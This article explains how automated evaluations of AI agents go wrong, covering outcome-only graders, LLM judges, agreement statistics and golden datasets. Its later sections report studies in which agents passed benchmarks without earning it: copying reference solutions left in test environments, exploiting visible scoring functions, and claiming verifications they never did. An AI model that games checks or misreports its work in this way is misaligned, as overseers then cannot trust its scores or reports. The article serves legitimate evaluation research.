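# How evaluations of AI agents fail: final-answer scoring, LLM judges with shared blind spots, and overfitting to golden datasets

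## How AI agents are tested and scored

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools. It looks something up, reads the result, changes a record or a file, and repeats this process until it stops. Agents answer customer complaints, repair software and operate ordinary computer programs. To evaluate an agent, testers give it tasks, record what it does, and apply a rule that turns the record into a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list release, funding and deployment among the decisions that rely on these scores.

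Most scoring is automatic because an evaluation can run to thousands of attempts and human reviewers are slow and expensive. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends automated tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that these tests cannot meet every objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automation encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily, which may differ from what they wanted to know.

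An evaluation follows a fixed order. The agent runs on a test case, the run produces a record, and a grader gives a verdict based on that record. Combining the verdicts gives a score that someone uses to make a decision. A hypothetical refund request illustrates each stage.

### From test case to trajectory

A test case consists of an input and a criterion for success. Suppose an online shop is testing its support agent, and the input is a customer who wants a refund for a $40 kettle, order 1182. The agent's instructions include the shop's written policy, which requires an eligibility check before every refund because some orders are past the 30-day limit. The test case also includes a gold annotation, meaning the approved answer. In this case, the refunds table should end up with one new row, for order 1182 and $40.00, and the reply to the customer should mention that amount.

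The test case then goes to the agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold. The model only produces text. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its prompt and tools, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score is always a score for the model and scaffold together. The worked example in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an evaluator has to specify: 40 hacking challenges, ten attempts at each, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, tools for running Bash and Python code, and a sealed-off Linux machine to run the code on. According to Kirgis and colleagues, small changes to the prompt, scaffold or token limit can change the result markedly.

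In the refund test, the agent opens the order and reads the price. It calls the refund tool with the right order number and amount, then tells the customer that $40.00 is on its way. It never calls the eligibility tool. The order happens to be eligible, so the customer gets what the policy allows. If the order were 45 days old, nothing the agent does would prevent the same refund.

The trajectory, also called a transcript, trace or log, is the full record of this run, including every message, tool call and tool result. The run ends with a final reply, which is what the agent tells the user, and a final state, which is what the database, files or website look like afterwards. These are easy to confuse, but they can differ. In Anthropic's example, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

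### What each kind of grader has to go on

The simplest grader is exact match, which compares the final reply, or a string inside it, with the gold annotation. The refund reply contains "40.00", so the run passes. A reply with "forty dollars" instead would fail, even though it is also correct. A final-state comparison ignores the wording and compares the database with the approved one. The database has one new row with the right order and amount, so the run passes this check too.

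Unit tests do the same job for software. They run the finished program and check that it behaves correctly, regardless of who wrote it or how. The refund task produces no program, but an engineer could write a similar assertion about the database, such as that order 1182 has exactly one refund and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. The run would pass that check too. These are all outcome checks. They examine only the final reply or the final state, and the skipped step changed neither.

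An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's work. The errors it can catch depend on what its prompt contains. Like exact match, a judge that receives only the final reply can't assess the steps that led to it. If the judge receives the whole trajectory but not the shop's policy, it has no basis for checking whether the agent verified eligibility, so a polite conversation with a correct refund looks acceptable even if the agent skipped that step. A judge that receives both has all the information it needs, but it still has to detect that the step is missing.

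A step check grades the agent's actions. The simplest version searches the list of tool calls for an eligibility check before the refund. Here it finds none and fails the run, and it is the only grader in this example certain to do so. But it is rigid, and would also fail an agent that worked out eligibility from the delivery date in the order record. Anthropic advises against grading exact sequences of tool calls for this reason. Teams often combine graders. Anthropic's example of a refund test uses a check on the final state, a list of required tool calls, a limit of ten turns and an LLM judge for tone. A team can require a run to pass every grader or set a threshold for a weighted total.

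### Three benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases and graders that lets different people score different agents in the same way.

τ-bench, from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, is a customer-service benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, in which the agent has a policy document and tools for a database while a second language model plays the customer. A run passes if the final database is identical to the approved one and the agent's messages contain the required facts, a condition that Yao and colleagues themselves describe as possibly necessary but not sufficient, since an agent might issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

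τ²-bench, from Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, keeps those two domains and adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode. Its designers can choose among several graders for each task, including a step check that looks for the expected actions, but the telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state.

SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) consists of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The agent must edit the code, and it passes if tests that failed before the original developers' fix now succeed and tests of existing behaviour still do. Professional developers later vetted a subset of 500 tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, with three annotations per task according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025). *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue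 Resolution* (2026) also lists versions for other programming languages, for problems that involve images, and for longer and harder repairs (SWE-bench Pro).

### How wrong a grader is

Graders disagree on real runs, as they do on the invented one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which an airline agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy did not allow the cancellation. The benchmark's own scoring failed the run because the cancellation left the database in the wrong state. An LLM judge read the courteous transcript and passed the run. Another grader, a simple rule that compares whether the task called for any database change with whether one occurred, labelled the run a "premature commitment". That rule would have passed the kettle refund, where the task did call for a change.

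To find out which grader to believe, evaluators need verdicts from somewhere else, usually from people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Suppose the shop's staff read 200 runs and find that 40 of them, like the kettle refund, break the policy. The shop then compares the staff's labels with the grader's verdicts:

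| Staff's label | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad run | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Good run | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The 30 bad runs that the grader passed are called false passes, and the 8 good runs that it rejected are called false fails. Recall is the share of real defects that the grader flags, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it rejects, here 8 of 160, or 5%. The shop's dashboard would show a pass rate of 91%, but by the staff's judgments it would be 80%.

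The grader and the staff agree on 162 of the 200 runs, which is 81% and sounds respectable. But a grader that passed everything without looking would agree with the staff on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p for the observed agreement and e for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of passes and fails. Then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The staff fail 20% of runs and the grader fails 9%, so the agreement expected by chance is e = 0.20 × 0.09 + 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.746. With observed agreement of 0.81, κ = (0.81 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746), or about 0.25. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

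Correcting for chance agreement matters for human labels too. Two annotators in Im's study judged whether 120 runs complied with the airline's or the shop's policy. In their second round they agreed on 74.2% of the runs, but their kappa was only 0.306 because both called most runs compliant and would have agreed on about 63% by chance.

Published error rates are also hard to interpret without knowing the denominator. Im reports that a judge built on GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model, had 39.9% false passes and 1.8% false fails on task correctness, both as shares of all runs. Humans labeled only about 43% of runs as bad, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the bad runs, a recall of about 8%.

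### From verdicts to a score

Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators usually run each test case several times. The most common aggregate score is the share of runs that pass. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can throw away bad attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where the agent must succeed with every customer.

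The estimate of pass^k for a test case that passed c times in n runs is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. A case that passed 6 times in 8 has an average pass rate of 75%. For k = 3, its pass^k is 20/56, about 36%, and its pass@k is 100%, because with only two failures any three runs must include a success. The benchmark's score is the mean over test cases. These formulas don't correct grading errors, so if the grader wrongly passes the kettle refund every time, the agent still looks consistent.

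### Golden datasets and the decision to release

A golden dataset is a fixed set of test cases with approved answers that a team uses to test its system repeatedly. Public benchmarks are golden datasets, but most companies that want one have to build it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 detailed case studies of working agents and a wider survey, found that 15 of the 20 teams had no golden dataset and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests with live users. Of the other five, one wrote its dataset from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from existing test cases, logs and support tickets. Teams usually started with a small set of questions and approved answers, then collected real user interactions and expanded the set with expert review. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, and encourages product managers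 and salespeople, as well as engineers, to write them.

Good test cases are hard to write because the gold annotation must be the only right answer. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory, and reworded the instruction until it allowed only one final database state. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with few or no successes. Some errors remained. The τ²-bench release that *MAD-OPD* (2026) uses includes more than 75 task fixes in the retail and airline domains, which started with a total of 165 tasks.

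Some golden datasets test the judge instead of the agent. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a release system for programs that answer questions from a company's documents. The system requires a set of human-labelled cases before an LLM judge may influence a release, with at least 30 cases for a rough check and 100 or more for real decisions. Two annotators label the set independently, and the judge is not expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

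Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and give a team something to improve, from regression tests, whose pass rate should stay near 100%, so that a drop signals that a change has broken something. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) proposes a rule for releases that uses test results to decide whether to promote the new version, hold it, or roll it back. Zeloni and colleagues' system can promote a version, block it, or ask for manual review. It can also return "not evaluable", so that missing evidence never counts as a pass.

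Their statistical rule shows how much uncertainty a small golden dataset leaves. It estimates the probability that the new version's true pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. A probability of 0.8 or more blocks the release, and one from 0.5 up to 0.8 sends it to a person for review. If the shop's old agent passed 90 of 100 cases and the new one passes 85, the probability is about 0.66, so a person has to review the release. In simulations where the new version was worse, the system still promoted it in 22% to 35% of trials, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive rule. These calculations assume that each pass or fail verdict is correct.

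### Where the score goes wrong

The kettle refund can get a wrong score at three points in this chain. First, a check of the final state can't detect the missing step. Second, an LLM judge with the policy in front of it may overlook the missing step for the same reason the agent did, especially if the two are similar models. Third, the score depends on which cases the team uses. A shop that has spent months adjusting its prompt until the same hundred refunds pass knows how its agent does on those hundred, but knows less about how it will handle the next customer.

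## Why a check of the final answer cannot see how it was reached

The kettle refund passed every outcome check because the skipped step changed nothing that those graders read. A larger model, a more careful prompt or several votes instead of one cannot help such a grader catch this kind of fault, as a short proof shows.

### The argument

Take a faulty run t and its clean twin t₀, which is the same run without the fault. In the kettle case, the twin calls the eligibility tool before it pays and is otherwise identical. A grader receives only part of what happened, which we can call its view, V(t). A judge of replies has the customer's request and the agent's final reply as its view. A database comparison has the final database. The chance that the grader flags a run depends only on the view, so we can write it as f(V(t)), where f covers everything about the grader, including its model, its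 prompt and any randomness in its answers. If the fault leaves the view unchanged, then V(t) = V(t₀), and therefore

f(V(t)) = f(V(t₀))

The grader flags the faulty run as often as it flags the clean one. Using a better model changes f, but f changes on both sides of the equation, so the two rates remain equal. Majority voting doesn't help either, because each vote is as likely to flag one run as the other. The rates can differ only if V changes. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, sets out the argument in this form and notes that it doesn't cover judges with tools, document retrieval or access to the environment, since these can gather more evidence.

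A grader can still appear to succeed by relying on a correlation. Suppose agents skip the eligibility check mostly on cheap orders, and the grader tends to flag replies about cheap orders. It will flag many of the faulty runs, but it will also flag cheap orders that the agent handled properly, because it is detecting cheap orders rather than skipped checks.

The same reasoning applies to finding where a fault began. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, built pairs of failed runs that ended with the same symptom but had the original error in different components. When they blanked out the fields recording what each component had decided, the two inputs became identical byte for byte. No fixed answer can be right for both runs, so a model could expect to score at most 50%. Five frontier models located between 40% and 100% of the errors with the full record. Without those fields, they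 located none and nearly always picked a later step where the error took effect.

An evaluator also can't count on a model to report that the evidence is missing. In a related test, Zhu and Pu told the models to abstain if the record didn't establish a single origin. On the more detailed ambiguous records, Claude Opus 5 still named an origin 12.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time.

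### Replies and final states

Checks of the reply and of the final state are both outcome checks, but they miss different faults. In the table, "yes" means only that the grader could detect the fault, because it leaves some trace in what the grader reads.

| Fault | Trace in the final reply | Trace in the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check, on an eligible order | No | No |
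| Agent reports a booking that doesn't exist | No | Yes |
| Agent refunds too much but states the right amount | No | Yes |
| Correct refund, with an invented promise in the reply | Yes | No |
| Agent grants a forbidden permission, then withdraws it | No | No |

False claims of success, like the nonexistent booking, are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that they made up 45–48% of agents' failures in the τ²-bench domains where only the agent has tools. A database comparison catches them. It also caught all 11 forbidden database changes in Im's human-labelled sample, while an LLM judge passed all 11. That judge was given the tool calls, however, so its misses can't be explained by seeing only the final answer.

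A final-state comparison can't catch a policy violation on the way to the right database, such as the unconfirmed return that Yao and colleagues had warned about. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports two τ²-bench retail runs of nearly this kind, in which the agent changed an address without getting confirmation first, and three more in which it made changes in an order that the policy forbids. All five received full reward. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline run that also got full credit, although the agent cancelled two reservations without the required check on whether the customer had already flown any of the flights. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such runs corrupt successes. They are not rare. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), about a quarter of the database changes that a standard agent made in passing airline runs, and nearly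 half in retail, lacked a lookup that should have come first.

"Final state" can mean more than one thing. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage NFTs, blockchain tokens that record who owns an asset, and compared three graders on the same runs. The first checked whether the goal and a few other conditions held in the final state, and whether the agent was right to finish, refuse or ask a question. The second also compared the states before and after the run. The third replayed the whole run.

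To test the graders, Wang and colleagues planted violations in correct runs. In 285 of the altered runs, assets that should have stayed in the user's account left it. The final-state grader caught 6 of these, and the before-and-after grader caught them all. In another 254, the agent gave an outside account permission to move a token and later revoked it. The final-state grader caught none of these, the before-and-after grader 15, and the replay all 254. While such a permission stands, the other account can take the token, so the user was at risk even if nothing was taken. All three graders accepted 366 legitimate alternative solutions, so the replay wasn't catching more violations simply by rejecting valid solutions too. In 3,195 unaltered runs by 15 models, the final-state grader passed 63 that the replay failed, 43 of them because of forbidden permissions.

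Some of this arguably doesn't matter, since a missing step isn't always a fault. Anthropic advises against grading exact sequences of tool calls, which allows for agents that take another valid route. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) criticises a full-reward run in which the agent cancelled a booking and didn't look it up again to confirm the change. Looking it up again is a sensible precaution, but the requirement came from a plan that the checking software had predicted, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it was necessary.

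Changing the test case can also expose some process faults without anyone reading the steps. If an agent never checks eligibility, the kettle case won't reveal it, but an order that is 45 days old will, because the refunds table will be wrong. Anthropic's advice to include both cases where an action should happen and cases where it shouldn't works the same way. The team has to think of a case where the omission changes the result, and for some violations no such case exists. For example, if the customer would have said yes, a return issued without confirmation leaves the same database as one issued with it.

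### Mohammadi's support desk

Measuring how much a judge misses requires runs whose faults are known. Human labels are a weak way to find those faults, because people also overlook skipped steps. Mohammadi avoided this problem by building the faults into the runs.

The experiment simulates a customer-support desk that handles refunds. Its seven tools find the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate to a person and reply. Of the six kinds of case, two call for a refund, either at full price or minus a restocking fee. The other four call for escalation because the return window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded it. The refund tool pays out whether or not anyone has checked eligibility. Mohammadi designed it this way, reasoning that a real payment system would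 do the same.

The agent is a script that always follows the procedure correctly. A second program takes one of its runs, makes a single edit at a known step and replays the edited list of calls, so that every tool result still comes from the simulated desk. The original run is the faulty run's clean parent. Each of the six edits produced 50 faulty runs:

| Fault type | What the edit does | Refund or escalation still correct? | Reply changed? |
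|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | At full price only | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds the order total although the check authorised less | No | No |
| Early stop | Ends before refunding or escalating, and says it is looking into the matter | No | Yes |
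| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply, such as a courier pickup | Yes | Yes |

Mohammadi calls a fault silent if the run still ends in the right refund or escalation, and loud if it doesn't. In the kettle refund, the skipped check is a silent fault. Of the 400 trajectories in the full set, 100 are clean, 175 contain silent faults and 125 contain loud ones. The label depends on the outcome, so a loud fault can leave the reply unchanged. An ignored result, for example, is loud because the customer gets too much money, but the reply still states the authorised amount.

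Five judges graded every run:

- a program with eight fixed rules and no language model
- a reply-only judge, Qwen2.5 14B, a small model that runs on a single workstation, which received the request and the final reply
- a step judge, the same model with the whole trajectory and an instruction to check each step against the procedure
- the step judge's prompt given to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B
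- a majority vote over three samples from the 14B step judge

All the language-model prompts included the same written procedure and list of fault types. The reply-only judge's prompt also included a warning that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of a failure.

### Recall that measures nothing

The reply-only judge flagged 34% of the wrong-tool faults, 34% of the invented arguments, 74% of the skipped checks and 76% of the ignored results. None of these faults changes the reply, so the judge's input was the same as for the clean parent and it can't have detected any of them. An evaluator who saw only the percentages might still conclude that the judge was mediocre on some process faults and fairly good on others.

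Mohammadi's remedy is a measure called paired discrimination, the judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on their clean parents. Among n pairs, let a be the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run and b the number in which it flags only the clean one. Then

Δ = (a − b) / n

A perfect judge scores +1, and one that ignores the fault scores 0 however many runs it flags.

| Fault type | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step judge: recall | Step judge: Δ |
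|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The variation from 34% to 76% came from the kinds of case in which the faults were planted. On clean runs, the reply-only judge flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 orders that the shop had already refunded. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs in the other three kinds of case. Wrong-tool faults and invented arguments can occur in any case, so about half of them fell in the three kinds where the judge flagged no clean runs. Skipped checks and ignored results can occur only where the agent issues a refund, and the judge flagged clean runs most often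 there.

Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall still overstates how well the judge detects faults. The judge flagged 33% of all clean runs and 76% of the runs with ignored results, which looks like a 43-point advantage, but the true advantage is zero. Across all six fault types, its recall was 61%, or 28 points above the false-alarm rate, while its paired discrimination was +0.163. For the 251 faulty runs whose clean parents were among the 100 clean runs, the judge flagged only the faulty run in 43 pairs and only the clean run in 2, and (43 − 2)/251 = 0.163. All 45 of these pairs involved the two fault types that change the reply.

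The experiment also can't establish whether a fault's loudness affects detection, because the loud and silent groups each contain only one fault type that changes the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the loud faults and 45% of the silent ones. These rates don't show that it is good at noticing the faults that cost money, because over half of its alarms on loud faults (55 of 105) were on runs whose reply was the same as the clean parent's. With pairing, the figures are +0.393 for loud faults, entirely from early stops, and +0.048 for silent ones, entirely from invented promises.

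Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge in October 2026 with the same model and effectively the same prompt, on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Its recall on the four reply-unchanged types dropped by up to 54 points, to between 20% and 26%. Paired discrimination remained zero, meaning the judge could not detect skipped checks in either run. A team that tracked only recall would have wrongly concluded that its judge had become much worse at detecting them.

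### What the alarms are worth

Three quarters of the runs in the experiment were faulty, which is far more than a working support desk would see. Suppose instead that 5% of 10,000 conversations contain a fault. The reply-only judge flags 61.3% of the 500 faulty ones, about 307. It also flags 33% of the 9,500 good ones, which is 3,135. Only 307 of 3,442 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if π is the share of faulty runs, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

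πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

Staff would find a fault in 5% of conversations picked at random, and in slightly less than twice that share of the flagged ones. Even this small gain depends on the mix of faults and cases being the same as in the experiment.

The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that is too few runs to establish a false-alarm rate of zero. If the rate were zero, the same formula would make all its alarms real. The 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%, and at that rate there would be about 342 false alarms and 428 real ones, so only about 55% of the alarms would be real. A team that wants to use such a judge on live traffic needs to test it on many more clean runs.

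### Judges that read the steps

When given the whole trajectory, the same 14B model detected all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged. It also identified the correct step for every fault it detected, except early stops, where the fault is a missing step.

The judge was weakest at catching faults in the reply. It caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. These were all 8 that offered a €10 voucher as an apology and 1 of the 42 that used one of the other three sentences. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which nothing in the record mentioned. The judge went through the six steps, found each of them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, its written reasoning mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. The judge missed these faults even though it could see them. The argument from identical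 views does not guarantee that a judge will catch every fault it can see.

Taking a majority vote of three samples tripled the cost and didn't help, because in 32 of the 42 invented promises it missed, none of the three samples had raised an alarm. The program with eight rules caught every fault of four types at no cost and without a false alarm. It missed every wrong-tool fault and every invented promise because it had no rule about reading the policy or about the content of replies.

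Llama 3.1 8B had the best recall of the five, 99%, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones, and its paired discrimination was −0.012. It did get some information from the record, since it named the step where the fault had been planted in 222 of its 297 correct detections, but its decision to flag a run didn't depend on whether the run contained a fault.

The step judge and the reply-only judge differed in their instructions as well as in what they read, so Mohammadi also tested the two missing combinations. When the 14B model was told to check each step but saw only the reply, its paired discrimination on the reply-unchanged faults was −0.01, and the difference from zero came from one verdict that changed between identical inputs. When it saw every step but was asked only to judge the reply, it scored +0.69, compared with +1.00 when told to check the steps. With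 the reply-only instruction, it still caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong-tool faults. So the judge could not detect these faults without seeing the steps, and the instruction to check them helped it catch the less blatant ones.

### How far the numbers carry

The zero on faults that leave the reply unchanged should hold for a judge of any size that reads only the request and the reply, because it reads the same text whether or not the fault occurred. The other figures come from one simulated desk and two small models, both well behind the best models of 2026. A stronger model might check the promises in the reply, and the false-alarm rates could be quite different.

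It is harder to say how often the zero applies in practice. In the experiment, two thirds of the faults left the reply unchanged because the injector was written that way. When an agent on the simulated desk refunds the wrong amount, its reply still states the right amount because the injector keeps the script's original reply. A real agent would probably report what it had paid. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B run the desk for 60 cases, and all 20 of its replies about refunds stated the amount it had refunded.

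The faults in those 60 cases were also unlike the planted ones. The rules and the outcome check found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops, which do change the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, along with 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on passed runs is 46 points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step judge, so reading the steps showed no advantage here. Thirteen faults are too few to rank the judges, the same model was both agent and judge, and the rules can't detect wrong-tool faults or invented promises. In the 7 faulty runs that the step judge passed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read as though it had settled the matter, a kind of fault the injector never produced.

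## How often benchmark passes and failures are wrong

Mohammadi's planted faults show what a grader can miss, but not how often the graders of real benchmarks are wrong. Measuring that requires rejudging recorded runs. Several groups did this in 2026 and found both wrong passes and wrong failures. Most reread only the passes or only the failures, so their percentages have different denominators.

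The denominator determines how much an error rate changes the score. Let s be the reported pass rate, u the share of passes that are wrong and w the share of failures that are wrong. The corrected pass rate is

s(1 − u) + (1 − s)w

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs, and 10% of the passes and 10% of the failures are wrong. Correcting the false passes lowers its score by 6 points, and correcting the false failures raises it by 4. If the agent passes 90% of its runs, the same error rates lead to corrections of 9 points down and 1 point up. False passes therefore matter more as agents improve, even if the error rates stay the same.

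### Passes that agents did not earn

An unearned pass is a run in which an agent gets full credit without doing the intended task. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) searched for unearned passes in 3,810 passing runs at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and reported the results in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. The runs came from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, and 29 model-benchmark pairings.

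In the pipeline, a program first searches each run for warning signs, such as contact with outside websites. A language model then reads the run, the submitted work and the grader's output, and labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. A violation requires evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific bypass or misrepresentation, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. Other unearned passes may only reflect a weak grader. In one, the agent put its tests in a new file although the task required an existing one. In another, the agent claimed to have verified a fact that didn't appear in the text it had retrieved.

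A second language model then looks for reasons to overturn the label. If the first model labeled the pass legitimate, the second looks for evidence of a violation without access to the first model's label. If the first labeled it unearned, the second checks whether the evidence supports that label. When the two disagree, a third model chooses the label. This process changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

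In a small human check of the pipeline, two authors independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 of them (87%), but their kappa was only 0.25. Across all three labels, they agreed on 31 runs (kappa 0.54), and the pipeline's label matched theirs in all 31.

The low kappa implies that the check included just one pass that both authors considered legitimate. One author was harsher in every disagreement, so 34 agreements and a kappa of 0.25 are possible only if 33 of the 34 runs they agreed on got one label and one got the other. The common label must have been "unearned", because only unearned passes could have produced the three extra disagreements that appeared with three labels. The check therefore supports the pipeline's judgment when a pass is unearned and the evidence is clear, but it can't establish how many legitimate passes the pipeline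 flags by mistake. Some reassurance on that point comes from MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, where the pipeline found no violations in 295 passed tasks for each of two models. How many unearned passes the pipeline wrongly accepts is unknown, because the authors didn't report a human review of a large sample of passes that it had called legitimate.

SWE-bench Pro had by far the highest violation rates. Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on tasks that both older models had passed. For the newest model, they used only the tasks in this set that it had also passed. The last two columns of the table use every task in the sample, 70 for the Claude models and 104 for the GPT models. The final column subtracts the tasks with violations from the passes.

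| Model | Compared tasks with a violation | 95% interval | Pass rate as scored | Pass rate without violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 (24%) | 15–38% | 94% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) | 60–84% | 74% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) | 4–25% | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 (2%) | 1–7% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) | 59–76% | 100% | 32% |
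| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) | 0–4% | 92% | 92% |

Fable 5 beats Fable 5.1 by 23 points under the benchmark's own scoring, but trails it by 27 when the violations are subtracted. Subtracting them all probably penalizes Fable 5 too much, since an agent that copied a solution might also have been able to write one. But readers can't tell from the original scores that the ranking could be reversed.

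The table also leaves out unearned passes that weren't violations. GPT-5.1 Codex had 29 of these, so 30% of its passes were unearned even though only 2% were violations. On the four other benchmarks, violation rates never exceeded 13%, but on one of them, Agents' Last Exam, 10 of Fable 5's 21 compared passes were either violations or otherwise unearned.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Luo and colleagues caution against reading the table as a history of how honest each model was, because they used existing runs and didn't equalise the conditions. In most of the violations on SWE-bench Pro, the model found the reference solution in material that the test environment had left accessible. Across all five benchmarks, violations of this kind fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer models may have stopped looking for the solution,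 or they may have run in environments where it was harder to reach. The recorded runs don't show which, and Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment.

Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one. A task counted as a violation if any passing attempt contained one, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to register a violation. The unequal attempts therefore don't explain the rise from 24% to 73%, and may have made it look smaller than it is.

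The violation rates cover only tasks that a model passed, which can distort comparisons between models. If a model stops taking a shortcut and can't solve the task honestly, it fails, and the task drops out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. When Luo and colleagues recalculated Fable 5's rate on only the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had also passed, it fell from 73% to 67%. Fable 5.1's rate on the same tasks was 11%, so the difference in tasks explains only about 7 points of the 62-point drop between the models.

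How often an agent exploits the scoring can depend more on the benchmark than on the model. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that OpenAI's o3 did so in 30.4% of runs on one research benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because agents could see the scoring function in the first. A single "cheating rate" for a model doesn't account for how much opportunity the test gave it to cheat.

### Closing a shortcut

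A repaired benchmark task can still contain a shortcut even if it passes the usual test, which is to replay the old run and confirm that the shortcut fails, then run a correct solution and confirm that it still passes. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the recorded route to some protected material, and the replay no longer reached it. But the environment still held another copy, which agents read in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed that copy and ran the task again, no agent reached the material and one passed legitimately.

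New attempts also show whether a repaired task is still solvable. In a robot-modelling task from Agents' Last Exam, three models had originally passed by retrieving a published description of the robot. Luo and colleagues then cut off outside access and gave each model three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once, and the other eight attempts failed. That pass shows that an agent can do the task without looking up the description. If all nine attempts had failed, it would have been unclear whether the repair had only removed a shortcut or had made the task impossible.

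All of this evidence comes from three repaired tasks. A repair that no agent defeats in a few attempts may still have a gap that a later model exploits.

### Other counts of cheating

Published estimates of cheating vary widely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, 41.5% of runs passed, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, leaving 26.1% of runs that passed without it. Kouremetis contrasts this with two earlier audits of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs.

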